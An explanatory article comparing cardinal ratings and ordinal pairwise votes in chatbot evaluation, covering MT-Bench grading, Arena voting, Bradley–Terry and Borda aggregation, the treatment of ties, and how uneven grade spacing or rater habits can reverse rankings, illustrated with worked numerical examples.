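# Cardinal ratings versus ordinal pairwise votes in chatbot evaluation

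## What do a rating and a pairwise vote each record?

A chatbot is a program that writes an answer to whatever a user types, called the prompt. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Comparing chatbots is hard because most prompts have no single correct answer. A travel post about Hawaii, for example, can be good or bad in many ways. Evaluators therefore collect opinions on the answers from people or from other AI models.

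A rating records a number or grade for one answer on its own, such as on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A pairwise vote records a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. Evaluators turn either into a ranking of models, and the two rankings can differ even when they come from the same judgments.

A pairwise vote is ordinal because it records which of two responses is better, but not by how much. Information is cardinal if the sizes of the differences are also meaningful. Ratings are numbers, but whether they are cardinal is an open question, because a judge's step from 6 to 7 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9.

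### One prompt, two answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a pair of answers that helps show the difference between a rating and a pairwise vote. GPT-3.5, then a leading OpenAI model, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, each answered a prompt asking for business etiquette norms in Japan. Both answers list business cards, punctuality and gifts. Answer A also covers dress code and, briefly, language, while answer B covers meetings and indirect speech.

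Suppose a judge rates two answers to the same prompt. The judge reads the prompt with answer A alone and gives it, say, an 8, then later reads the prompt with answer B, with A out of sight, and gives it a 7. The record now holds two numbers, one for each answer, and the judge has not compared the answers. In a pairwise vote, the judge reads both answers side by side and picks A, and the record holds a single entry, "A over B".

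In the actual vote on the etiquette pair, GPT-4 was the judge and preferred whichever answer came first. To guard against this bias, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. The etiquette pair therefore counts as a tie. Single ratings avoid this bias because the judge sees only one answer, but they have other problems.

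An evaluator can convert two ratings into a vote. If A gets 8 and B gets 7, A wins, and equal ratings make a tie. Zheng and colleagues did this to check GPT-4's ratings against human votes. A single vote can't be converted back into ratings, because on a scale from 1 to 10 a vote for A fits 45 pairs of ratings, including both 8 and 7 and 10 and 1. A converted vote is still an inference, since a judge who gave A 8 and B 7 separately might have picked B when comparing the answers side by side.

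### Grading on MT-Bench

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known example of the rating procedure. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math, coding and roleplay, so each model produces 160 answers. The first turn might ask for a blog post about Hawaii, and the second for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

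GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a competing answer, a method Zheng and colleagues call single-answer grading. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and requires a short explanation followed by a number. It doesn't define any of the ten scores, so GPT-4 has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7.

Pairwise judging uses the same 80 questions, but the judge model is told to read both answers and output A, B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues preferred grading for their leaderboard because it takes fewer judgments. With 28 models, grading takes 4,480 judgments, while comparing every pair of models on every turn takes 60,480, or twice that if each comparison is repeated with the order swapped. They also noted that grades may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than votes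 do if the judge model changes.

### Voting on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that has collected votes since April 2023. By June 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million votes. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and according to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the rankings. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models.

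*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lets visitors choose the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who cannot decide may also keep chatting until a winner emerges. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) copied this design, including the four options, to compare chatbots trained by AI agents.

Arena has since added votes with fewer options. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the results. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), users in these battles pick A, pick B or skip, and Arena discards the skips, so these votes include no ties. The voters tended to favour the answer on the left, much as GPT-4 had favoured the first answer, and Arena now corrects for this bias when it computes the scores.

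Chiang and colleagues say they use pairwise votes because it is difficult to hold so many strangers to one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they like better.

MT-Bench and Arena differ in their prompts, their judges and the form of the judgment. MT-Bench has an AI judge rate answers to fixed questions, while Arena has users vote between two answers to their own prompts. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reports both scores. GPT-3.5-turbo scored slightly higher than Claude-v1 on MT-Bench (7.94 to 7.90) but lower on Arena (1130 to 1178). Any of the three differences could be responsible, so a disagreement like this cannot by itself show how the choice between rating and voting affects the results.

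### From records to a ranking

The simplest summary of ratings is the mean. If $x_{m,q,t}$ is the grade of model $m$ on turn $t$ of question $q$, its MT-Bench score is

$$\bar{x}_m = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{q=1}^{80}\sum_{t=1}^{2} x_{m,q,t}.$$

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, and LLaMA-13B, a model without any training as an assistant, 2.61.

The simplest summary of votes is the win rate, the share of its votes that a model wins. Zheng and colleagues compute it against each rival separately and then average over the rivals. On a site like Arena, a raw win rate depends on which opponents a model faces, so a middling model that mostly faces weak ones will look strong.

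The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, deals with this by giving every model a strength $\xi$ and assuming that only the difference in strength matters:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}.$$

Arena estimates each model's strength by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable, so beating a strong rival raises a model's estimated strength more than beating a weak one. It also gives less weight to pairings that occur often, so that the choice of which models to pair does not skew the result.

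Published scores use a friendlier unit that comes from chess, where $R = 400\,\xi/\ln 10$ plus a constant. In these points the formula reads

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

If one model is rated 100 points above another, the formula predicts that it should win $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%, of the votes between them. If a third model is rated another 100 points lower, the formula predicts that the top model beats it 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. The method assumes this, and real votes may not match the prediction.

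### Ties and "both are bad"

Many pairwise votes have no winner. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws made up roughly 30 to 40% of the battles in three sets of Arena data. How to count draws is a matter of convention, and the choice affects the win rate. Suppose A wins 50 votes against B, loses 30 and ties 20. A's win rate is 62.5% if the analyst drops the ties, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 50% if ties stay in the total but add no wins.

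A draw usually counts as half a win for each model. Huang and colleagues, who fit their scores the same way Arena's leaderboard does, record a vote for A as 1, a vote for B as 0, and both "tie" and "both are bad" as ½. The early Arena code counted a draw as one win plus one loss, which has nearly the same effect. Under either method, a draw pulls the two models' scores closer together.

"Both are bad" is the only button on the page that records a level of quality, because the visitor judges the answers against their own standard, as a rater would. Counting this vote as ½ makes it indistinguishable from a tie between two excellent answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a public version of the voting data, instead gives "both bad" the value 0, the same as a loss, and an annotation tool from NVIDIA lowers both models' scores.

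Tang and colleagues doubt that a draw means two models are equally good. When they predicted each battle from earlier ones, leaving scores unchanged after draws improved the predictions by about 1% for Bradley–Terry and 3% for Elo, the rating method used in chess. These gains were small but appeared in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and scoring method, and leaving out the same number of votes at random did not improve the predictions. Draws were about a third more likely on prompts that an AI model had labelled very easy or highly objective, while closeness in score hardly predicted them. A draw on a question everybody can answer, such as the capital of France, mostly shows that the question is easy.

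### What may be done to the numbers

Whether it makes sense to average grades depends on the type of scale, a concept that the psychologist S. S. Stevens made standard in the 1940s. Types of scale differ in which changes you can make to all the numbers at once without altering what they mean.

| Scale | Permitted change | What survives it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which is higher | Finishing places in a race |
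| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | Which is higher, and how differences compare | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | All of the above, and "twice as much" | Length |

The grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on an ordinal scale could equally be labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 50. This relabelling preserves the order of the models' medians, but it can change which model has the higher average. An average is safe only if the grades form at least an interval scale. Anyone who averages ratings on a Likert scale (a short scale of ordered grades, usually five or seven) assumes that the grades are evenly spaced, and an MT-Bench score depends on the same assumption about ten grades. Such grades should not be treated as a ratio scale, because an 8 is not twice a 4, particularly on a scale that starts at 1.

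A single vote is ordinal, so it records which answer the voter preferred but not by how much. Bradley–Terry scores are calculated from how often one model beats another. Adding 200 points to every model's score changes no prediction, and the scaling factor of 400 is a convention, so the scores behave like an interval scale. However, they measure the odds of winning a vote, not how much better the answers are. A 100-point gap means the higher-scoring model wins 64% of the votes, whether voters found the losing answers nearly as good or useless. If model A is only slightly better than model B but every voter notices, A wins every vote and the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite.

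### Judgments about answers, conclusions about models

Each rating or vote applies to particular answers, not to a model as a whole. Arena voters compare answers from two models, and the MT-Bench judge grades one answer at a time. To conclude that one model is better than another, evaluators must also choose which prompts to include and how much weight to give each.

The ranking of two models on MT-Bench can depend on whether the test includes follow-up questions. LMSYS reported that WizardLM-13B, an open model, averaged 7.12 on the first turns and 5.59 on the second, while Vicuna-13B averaged 6.81 and 5.96. WizardLM leads by 0.31 on opening questions, but Vicuna leads by 0.37 on follow-ups and by 0.03 over all 160 answers. If the test had included only the opening questions, WizardLM would have ranked above Vicuna with the same grades.

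On Arena, comparing models from votes on their answers is even less direct because, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, a prompt given to one pair of models is almost never given to another pair. If one user asks two models about a contract and another asks two different models for a poem, the Bradley–Terry fit connects the four through opponents they have in common. This requires many votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 before a model joins the leaderboard, and Arena shows the best and worst rank that the statistical uncertainty allows next to each model's rank.

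The analyst can also change the conclusion without changing the votes. In the first round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA Instruct, a chatbot that NVIDIA itself had trained, scored highest, with 1,182 points. The best agent-trained model scored 1,161, which implies that NVIDIA Instruct would win about 53% of votes between the two. People tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, so Huang and colleagues refitted the same votes with a correction for length and formatting. The two models then scored 1,095 and 1,094.

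## How can the same judgments put a different model first?

Suppose an evaluator converts a judge's ratings of two models' answers into votes, adding no new opinions or mistakes. One model can still have the higher average rating while the other wins most of the votes. This is a reversal, and a small table of grades is enough to produce one.

### Ten prompts, two winners

Models A and B answer ten prompts, and the judge rates every answer from 1 to 10. A gets 8 on seven prompts and 3 on the other three, while B gets 7 on all ten.

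| Prompts | A's rating | B's rating | A minus B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 8 | 7 | +1 | A |
| Three | 3 | 7 | −4 | B |
| All ten | 6.5 on average | 7.0 on average | −0.5 on average | A wins 7 to 3 |

B has the higher average, but A wins 70% of the votes. A usually wins narrowly, and when it loses, it loses badly.

Let $D_q$ be A's rating minus B's rating on prompt $q$, and let $n$ be the number of prompts. The gap between the two averages is the mean of these differences:

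$$\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} D_q.$$

A vote keeps only the sign of the difference, which is +1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie. A's lead in votes, as a share of all prompts, is

$$\frac{\text{wins for A}-\text{wins for B}}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}(D_q).$$

In the example, the first formula gives (7 − 12)/10 = −0.5, and the second gives (7 − 3)/10 = +0.4. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes the same contrast using the median. With two systems and no ties, the Bradley–Terry score puts A first exactly when the median of $D$ is above zero, and here the median is +1.

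This arithmetic takes the grades as evenly spaced, and uneven grades can cause reversals of their own.

Votes, unlike averages, also depend on which prompt each grade belongs to. Suppose one model gets 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on five prompts, and another gets 6, 7, 8, 9 and 5 on the same five. Both average 7, but the second model wins four of the five votes. Peyrard and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prompts an advantage of votes, because some prompts are easier than others and a vote compares two systems on the same prompt.

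### Which differences cause a reversal

Suppose A leads by $g$ points on a share $p$ of the prompts and trails by $\ell$ points on the rest. A wins the vote if $p$ is above one half, and B has the higher average if

$$\frac{\ell}{g}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ at 70%, A's average loss must be more than 2.33 times its average win for the ratings to reverse the vote. In the example it is four times as large. The required ratio rises as A's losses become rarer. If A leads by one point on 90% of the prompts, its average loss would have to exceed nine points, the widest gap possible on a scale from 1 to 10, so the ratings cannot reverse the vote. Ties make a reversal easier. If A leads by one point on 6 of 100 prompts, trails by nine on 5 and ties on the other 89, it wins the vote 6 to 5, but its average rating is 0.39 points lower.

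A reversal cannot happen if the differences are symmetric about their mean, so that for every prompt on which A does two points better than its average margin, there is another on which it does two points worse. The mean and median of $D$ are then equal, so if the mean is positive, at least as many prompts favour A as favour B. The votes can still tie, for example when A leads by three points on half the prompts and trails by one on the other half.

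Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, used real outputs to test how rare failures affect rankings. They took texts that six systems had rewritten to reverse the emotional tone, appended long random strings to a random 5% of the outputs, and recomputed the rankings. The corrupted systems fell nearly to the bottom on two scores that count the edits separating an output from the correct text. The Bradley–Terry ranking hardly moved, since damage to one output in twenty can change only a small share of the comparisons. However, a third score, which measures overlapping characters, also stayed largely stable. It cannot drop below zero, whereas an edit count grows with the length of the added string. Ratings from 1 to 10 also have a floor, which limits how far one terrible answer can lower an average.

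Before chatbots became common, Peyrard and colleagues measured how often the two methods disagree. They computed both the mean and the Bradley–Terry score from the same automatic metric scores for each output in 296 evaluations of translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue systems. The two methods ordered 9% of the 73,471 pairs of systems differently. The top system differed in 40% of the evaluations, since a single swap at the top is enough to change it. Larger test sets reduced the disagreement only to about 10%, so small samples do not explain it. The share may be different for ratings by people or AI judges, because disagreement varied with the metric and was highest for BLEU, an older measure of word overlap.

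Which ranking is correct in a reversal depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Peyrard and colleagues argue for the votes. They say that anyone who trusts the mean must then believe that the better system does worse on most of the test. If the hard prompts matter more, the test should contain more of them. That advice works when the failures are mostly on a recognisable kind of prompt. If A fails unpredictably on three prompts in ten, the evaluator has no particular kind of prompt to add, and A's users still get three bad answers in ten.

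*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) treats the mean score as correct and the ranking from pairwise votes as mistaken when the two disagree. It compares three imaginary robot controllers by the share of a task each one completes. The first two complete either the whole task or none of it, and they succeed on 30% and 70% of trials respectively. The third completes either 80% or 90% of the task, with equal odds. Their averages are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.85, so the third has the highest mean. But the second controller outscores the third on 70% of trials, so the Bradley–Terry ranking puts the second controller first. Running more trials narrows the error bars without changing this order.

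Badithela and colleagues limit this criticism to tasks where an evaluator can observe performance directly. Anyone can check how far a robot got through a task, so they see no reason to replace that measure with wins and losses. The quality of a chatbot's answer is harder to measure, and they accept that votes add something there.

### What noise does to the votes

So far, the better-rated answer has won every vote. Real voters make mistakes, and they make more of them when two answers are close. A common way to model this is to let the probability of a vote for A rise along an S-shaped logistic curve as $D$ grows:

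$$P(\text{vote for A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-sD}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, with a difference in ratings on one prompt in place of a difference in strength. The slope $s$ sets how reliable the voters are. With a slope of 1 per point, a voter picks A's answer 73.1% of the time when it is one point better and 1.8% of the time when it is four points worse. A's share of the votes in the ten-prompt example is then

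$$0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.018=0.517.$$

A still wins, but only just. Halving the slope changes the winner.

| Slope per point | Vote for A when it leads by 1 | Vote for A when it trails by 4 | A's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 11.9% | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |

The winner changes at a slope of about 0.85, below which the noisier votes give the same order as the ratings. A loses more votes to mistakes than B does because A's seven wins are narrow and B's three are wide. As voters become less reliable, the narrow wins approach 50/50 while the wide ones stay fairly safe. How often voters make mistakes therefore reflects the size of the differences, which error-free votes don't record at all.

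The rating order would always survive if the probability of a vote rose in a straight line with $D$:

$$P(\text{vote for A})=\tfrac{1}{2}+cD.$$

Averaging this probability over the prompts gives one half plus $c$ times the mean of $D$. A then wins more than half the votes exactly when its average rating is higher, whatever the pattern of wins and losses. On a scale from 1 to 10, $D$ can reach 9, so $c$ can be at most 1/18 to keep the probability between 0 and 1. With $c = 1/18$, A wins 47.2% of the votes in the example.

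A logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so a low enough slope restores the order of the ratings. But as the slope falls, the win rate moves towards 50%, and it takes many more votes to tell the models apart.

Straight-line voting would require odd voters, who always spotted a difference of nine points but picked the worse answer 44% of the time when the difference was one point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that only a straight line works, because with any curve that bends, two populations can produce the same share of votes while differing in which answer has the higher average value.

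Moderate noise can even reverse the result. Suppose A leads B by one point on five prompts, trails by three on four and leads by nine on the last. A leads by 0.2 points on average and wins 6 to 4 if the votes are error-free. With a slope of 0.5, A's share of the votes drops to 48.3% and B wins. With more noise, at a slope of 0.1, A leads again with 50.4%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that if the differences are symmetric about their mean, the answer with the higher average value wins the majority even when the votes follow a logistic curve. Each difference above the mean has a partner equally far below it, and when the mean is positive, the chances of a vote for A in each pair add up to more than one. Noise also breaks the draw described earlier, where A leads by three on half the prompts and trails by one on the rest. With a logistic slope of 1, A gets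 61% of the votes.

### When people differ instead of prompts

$D$ can also vary between people who judge the same two answers. The arithmetic is the same, but a reversal now means that most people slightly prefer one answer while a minority strongly prefers the other.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college. The company asks users which answers they prefer, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and would rather see something else, so training on their votes teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. The answers become slightly better for most users, but poorer users lose advice they need to afford college. The average benefit falls even though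 most people get the answer they voted for.

The ten-prompt example becomes a case of this kind if 70% of people find A's answer one point better and 30% find it four points worse. Aouad and colleagues show how large the imbalance can get. With a slope of 1, a person who finds A's answer one point better votes for A with probability 0.731, so votes for A from the 70% alone make up 0.7 × 0.731, or 51.2%, of all votes. A therefore wins no matter how much worse the other 30% find its answer.

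Aouad and colleagues also explain that a single Bradley–Terry model, fitted to votes from people who disagree, in effect weights each person's preferences by the average of $p(1-p)$ over many pairs, where $p$ is the chance that the person chooses the first of two answers. A voter who picks one answer 73% of the time has a value of about 0.20 on that pair, and a voter who picks it 98% of the time has about 0.02, so the people with the clearest preferences count least. They derive this exact weighting for the case where the differences between the answers' features follow a normal distribution.

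To see how much this matters, they simulated 200 people, each modelled on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. The standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12% of the pairs. A fit that maximizes the number of votes it predicts correctly, and so tends to side with the majority on each pair, reduced this to 8%. The simulated preferences were not symmetric, so the improvement did not depend on the condition in the proof. However, the "true" averages were inferred from the estimated voting probabilities, and nobody asked the real people how much they liked the answers.

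Whether an evaluator should give strong preferences more weight is a separate question. Doing so requires measuring how strongly people feel and comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose example favours the minority, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Many answers and the Borda count

With two options, the one that wins the majority of votes ranks first. With three or more, a Bradley–Terry fit has to reduce all the pairwise results to one score per option. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what this score measures when the votes depend on hidden context, their term for anything the fit does not include, such as who is voting, which goal the voter has in mind or what day it is. Their work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on human votes, but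 the same fitting procedure produces a leaderboard.

They prove that the fitted scores put the options in the order of their Borda count. In this setting, an option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a vote against each option in the set:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b),$$

where $m$ is the number of options and an option counts as tying with itself. The rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century.

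The proof is short, and Halpern and colleagues trace its main step back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on the problem before Bradley and Terry. When the fit is as good as it can be, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_a-\xi_b)}}.$$

The right-hand side increases with an option's strength $\xi_a$, so an option with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted strength, even if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the individual votes badly.

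The result assumes unlimited votes, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and scores that can be set independently for each option. A leaderboard meets the last condition because each model has its own score. Training often does not, because a neural network scores every possible answer with the same parameters. Arena gives less weight to pairings that occur often, which brings its fit closer to one based on equally likely pairs.

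Ranking options by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average value, even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example of this with three options and voters who make no mistakes.

| Option | Value to voters | Average value | Votes won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.57 |
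| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 0.33 |

X has by far the highest average rating and beats both rivals, but Y ranks first because 90% of people find it slightly better than Z. The fitted scores put Y about 25 points above X on Arena's scale. That gap implies that X would win 46% of the votes between them, but X actually wins 60%.

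Y is a mild option that few people dislike, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding breadth of support over depth. But in the ten-prompt and robot examples, the votes put the more erratic competitor first. Votes reward winning often, and an option can win often either by being a safe compromise or by being slightly better most of the time and terrible otherwise.

The Borda order can also change with the choice of comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider two equally common types of user and three answers:

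| Answer | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Votes follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1. If the first two answers appear equally often and the third makes up 2% of the answers drawn for comparison, the fit puts the second answer on top. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the fit puts the first answer on top, even with unlimited votes and no change in anyone's opinion.

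Noise also affects the ranking. When all three answers appear equally often, the first answer leads, but halving the slope puts the second answer ahead of it, which agrees with the averages.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They inferred how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four possible replies, then treated the replies as competing options. The Borda winner was only the second or third choice of each group. The reply with the highest average value was "not at all likely", the Republicans' top choice. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. Because the values came from a model of how people choose, the example shows that realistic splits of opinion can produce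 the effect, but it doesn't measure how strongly anyone felt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average agree if hidden context adds random variation to each option's value, drawn independently from the same distribution, and small differences between these variations are possible. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting these conditions, but a dispute between groups does not, because it affects some options much more than others.

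When no such condition holds, a better fitting method cannot solve the problem. Suppose everyone values option X at 0. In one population, half the people value option Y at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value Y at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split their votes evenly between X and Y, so a method that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both, even though Y is better than X on average in the first and worse in the second. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average value a method can lose in the worst case.

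## How do the spacing of grades and raters' habits change a ranking?

An average rating depends on the assumptions, made in the examples so far, that every step between grades is the same size and that one rater's 8 equals another's. If the steps are uneven, or if strict raters grade one model more often than lenient raters do, the model with the higher average may not be the one the raters prefer. A vote doesn't need either assumption, because strict and lenient raters who prefer A's answer will all pick it.

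### Relabelling the grades

Suppose a judge grades two models from 1 to 5. Model A gets a 5 on half the prompts and a 2 on the other half, and model B always gets a 3. A leads with an average of 3.5 to B's 3. But the judge may consider a 2 useless and a 3 good enough, so that the step from 2 to 3 is worth five times as much as any other. To reflect this, we can relabel the grades 1 to 5 as 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8. The grades keep their order, but A now averages (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and B averages 6, so B leads.

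A formula shows which labels favour which model. Let $g_k$ be the size of the step from grade $k$ to the next grade, and let $S_A(k)$ be the share of A's grades that are higher than $k$. Then

$$\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\,\bigl[S_A(k)-S_B(k)\bigr].$$

| Step | A's grades above the step | B's grades above the step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 50% | 100% | −50 points |
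| 3 to 4 | 50% | 0% | +50 points |
| 4 to 5 | 50% | 0% | +50 points |

A leads only if the gap between grades 3 and 5 is larger than the gap between grades 2 and 3. With even spacing, it is twice as large, but with the new labels the gaps are 2 and 5, respectively.

If A's share were at least as high as B's at every step, no term in the sum could be negative, and no relabelling could put B ahead. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) explain in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* that the order of two averages stays the same under every relabelling if and only if one set of grades dominates the other. When neither does, an analyst can put either model first by making a step that favours it large enough. To check for dominance, an analyst only needs to count how often each model received each grade.

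Chen and colleagues therefore suggest comparing medians, but on a five-grade scale, many good models would share a median of 4. In the example, half of A's grades are 2 and half are 5, so any value from 2 to 5 could serve as its median.

Dominance doesn't settle who wins the vote. Suppose the two models get these grades on three prompts:

| Prompt | A's grade | B's grade | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
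| First | 2 | 1 | A |
| Second | 3 | 2 | A |
| Third | 1 | 3 | B |

Each model gets one 1, one 2 and one 3, so their averages are equal however the grades are spaced, but A wins two votes to one. If B's last grade were a 4, B would have a 1, a 2 and a 4 against A's 1, 2 and 3. B would then have the higher average under any spacing, yet A would still win the vote. A reversal like this comes from how the grades pair up on each prompt, so uneven spacing cannot explain it.

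The spacing of grades can explain other reversals. In the ten-prompt example from the previous section, B scores 7 on every prompt and has the higher average, but A wins the vote with a mix of 8s and 3s. If the step from 7 to 8 were 1.8 times as large as each step between 3 and 7, A would win by both methods.

### How uneven real grades are

The labels 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8 are extreme, and few judges may think of the grades that way. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the steps between labels by the largest standard deviation possible on that scale. This index is 0 for even steps and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. It is 0.50 for the extreme labels and 0.17 for 0, 3, 7, 9 and 11, the least uneven labels that tie A and B.

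Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the grades to be. The sliders started in random positions, which score about 0.3 on average on an index of uneven spacing. Participants who passed the attention and comprehension checks averaged 0.17 after corrections for low effort and for people who had meant to space the grades evenly.

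An average person's scale is therefore just uneven enough to make A and B tie, but only if the uneven gaps fall between the right grades. Judges of chatbot answers may use grades differently from people rating their own lives.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated about 28,000 results from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Relabelling could change the sign of about 60% of the results if they allowed any labels, and about 25% if they allowed only plausible ones. Precise estimates were much harder to reverse. The relative sizes of effects were less robust than their signs, which suggests that claiming "A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C" is riskier than claiming that A ranks above B and B above C.

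An analyst can also estimate the steps between grades instead of assuming them. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends ordinal regression for this. The method assumes that each rater has an impression of quality on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into grades. An impression between the second and third cutpoints, for example, becomes a 3. The regression finds the cutpoints and average impressions that best reproduce how often each grade appears.

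This replaces one assumption with another, usually that the hidden impressions follow a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues point out that neither of two normal distributions with different spreads dominates the other, so stretching parts of the hidden scale can still reverse the order of their averages. This matters whenever one model is more erratic than the other, as A is here.

The choice of scale may matter little in practice. *GENIE* (2021), a platform for human evaluation, tested five-grade and two-grade ratings on a question-answering task, combining them either by averaging or by taking the majority label. All the combinations gave broadly stable results from day to day, and averaged five-grade ratings were the most stable by a small margin. But this test would not detect unevenly spaced grades, because the spacing can be equally uneven every day.

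### Rounding bias and incomparable raters

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) ask when average ratings match what raters prefer. They cite a 2019 survey of 38 papers that found 31 that treated Likert grades as evenly spaced, only one of which gave a reason. They use the economic concept of utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, and treat a model as a lottery because each prompt can lead to many answers. If each rating measures the utility of one answer, the average rating estimates the model's expected utility.

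Ranking models this way matches a rater's preferences only if the rater prefers whichever model has the higher expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees this for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the rater can compare any two models.
- **Transitivity:** a rater who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
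- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** mixing X and Y with the same share of Z doesn't change which is better.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that independence often fails. Suppose a company prefers model X to model Y, and neither ever produces offensive text. If the company mixed a little of an offensive model into each, both might become unusable, and it would no longer prefer X. They make a similar objection to votes, which can favour a model that sometimes fails catastrophically.

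Even a rater who meets all four conditions and sees the grades as evenly spaced can produce a misleading average. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 5 and the rater rounds up, so an answer with utility above 2 and up to 3 gets a 3. Let $r$ be the amount that rounding adds to an answer's utility. A model's average rating is then its average utility plus its average $r$.

Their first proposition is that ratings overestimate X relative to Y if rounding adds more to X on average. The second states when this reverses the order. If X has the higher average utility, Y still gets the higher average rating whenever

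$$\mathbb{E}[u_X]-\mathbb{E}[u_Y]<\mathbb{E}[r_Y]-\mathbb{E}[r_X].$$

For example, suppose all of X's answers are worth 2.9, while half of Y's are worth 2.1 and half 3.1. X averages 2.9 and Y averages 2.6. Rounding up gives X only 3s and Y equal numbers of 3s and 4s, so Y leads by 3.5 to 3. Rounding adds 0.1 to X's average and 0.9 to Y's, and this difference of 0.8 exceeds X's true lead of 0.3.

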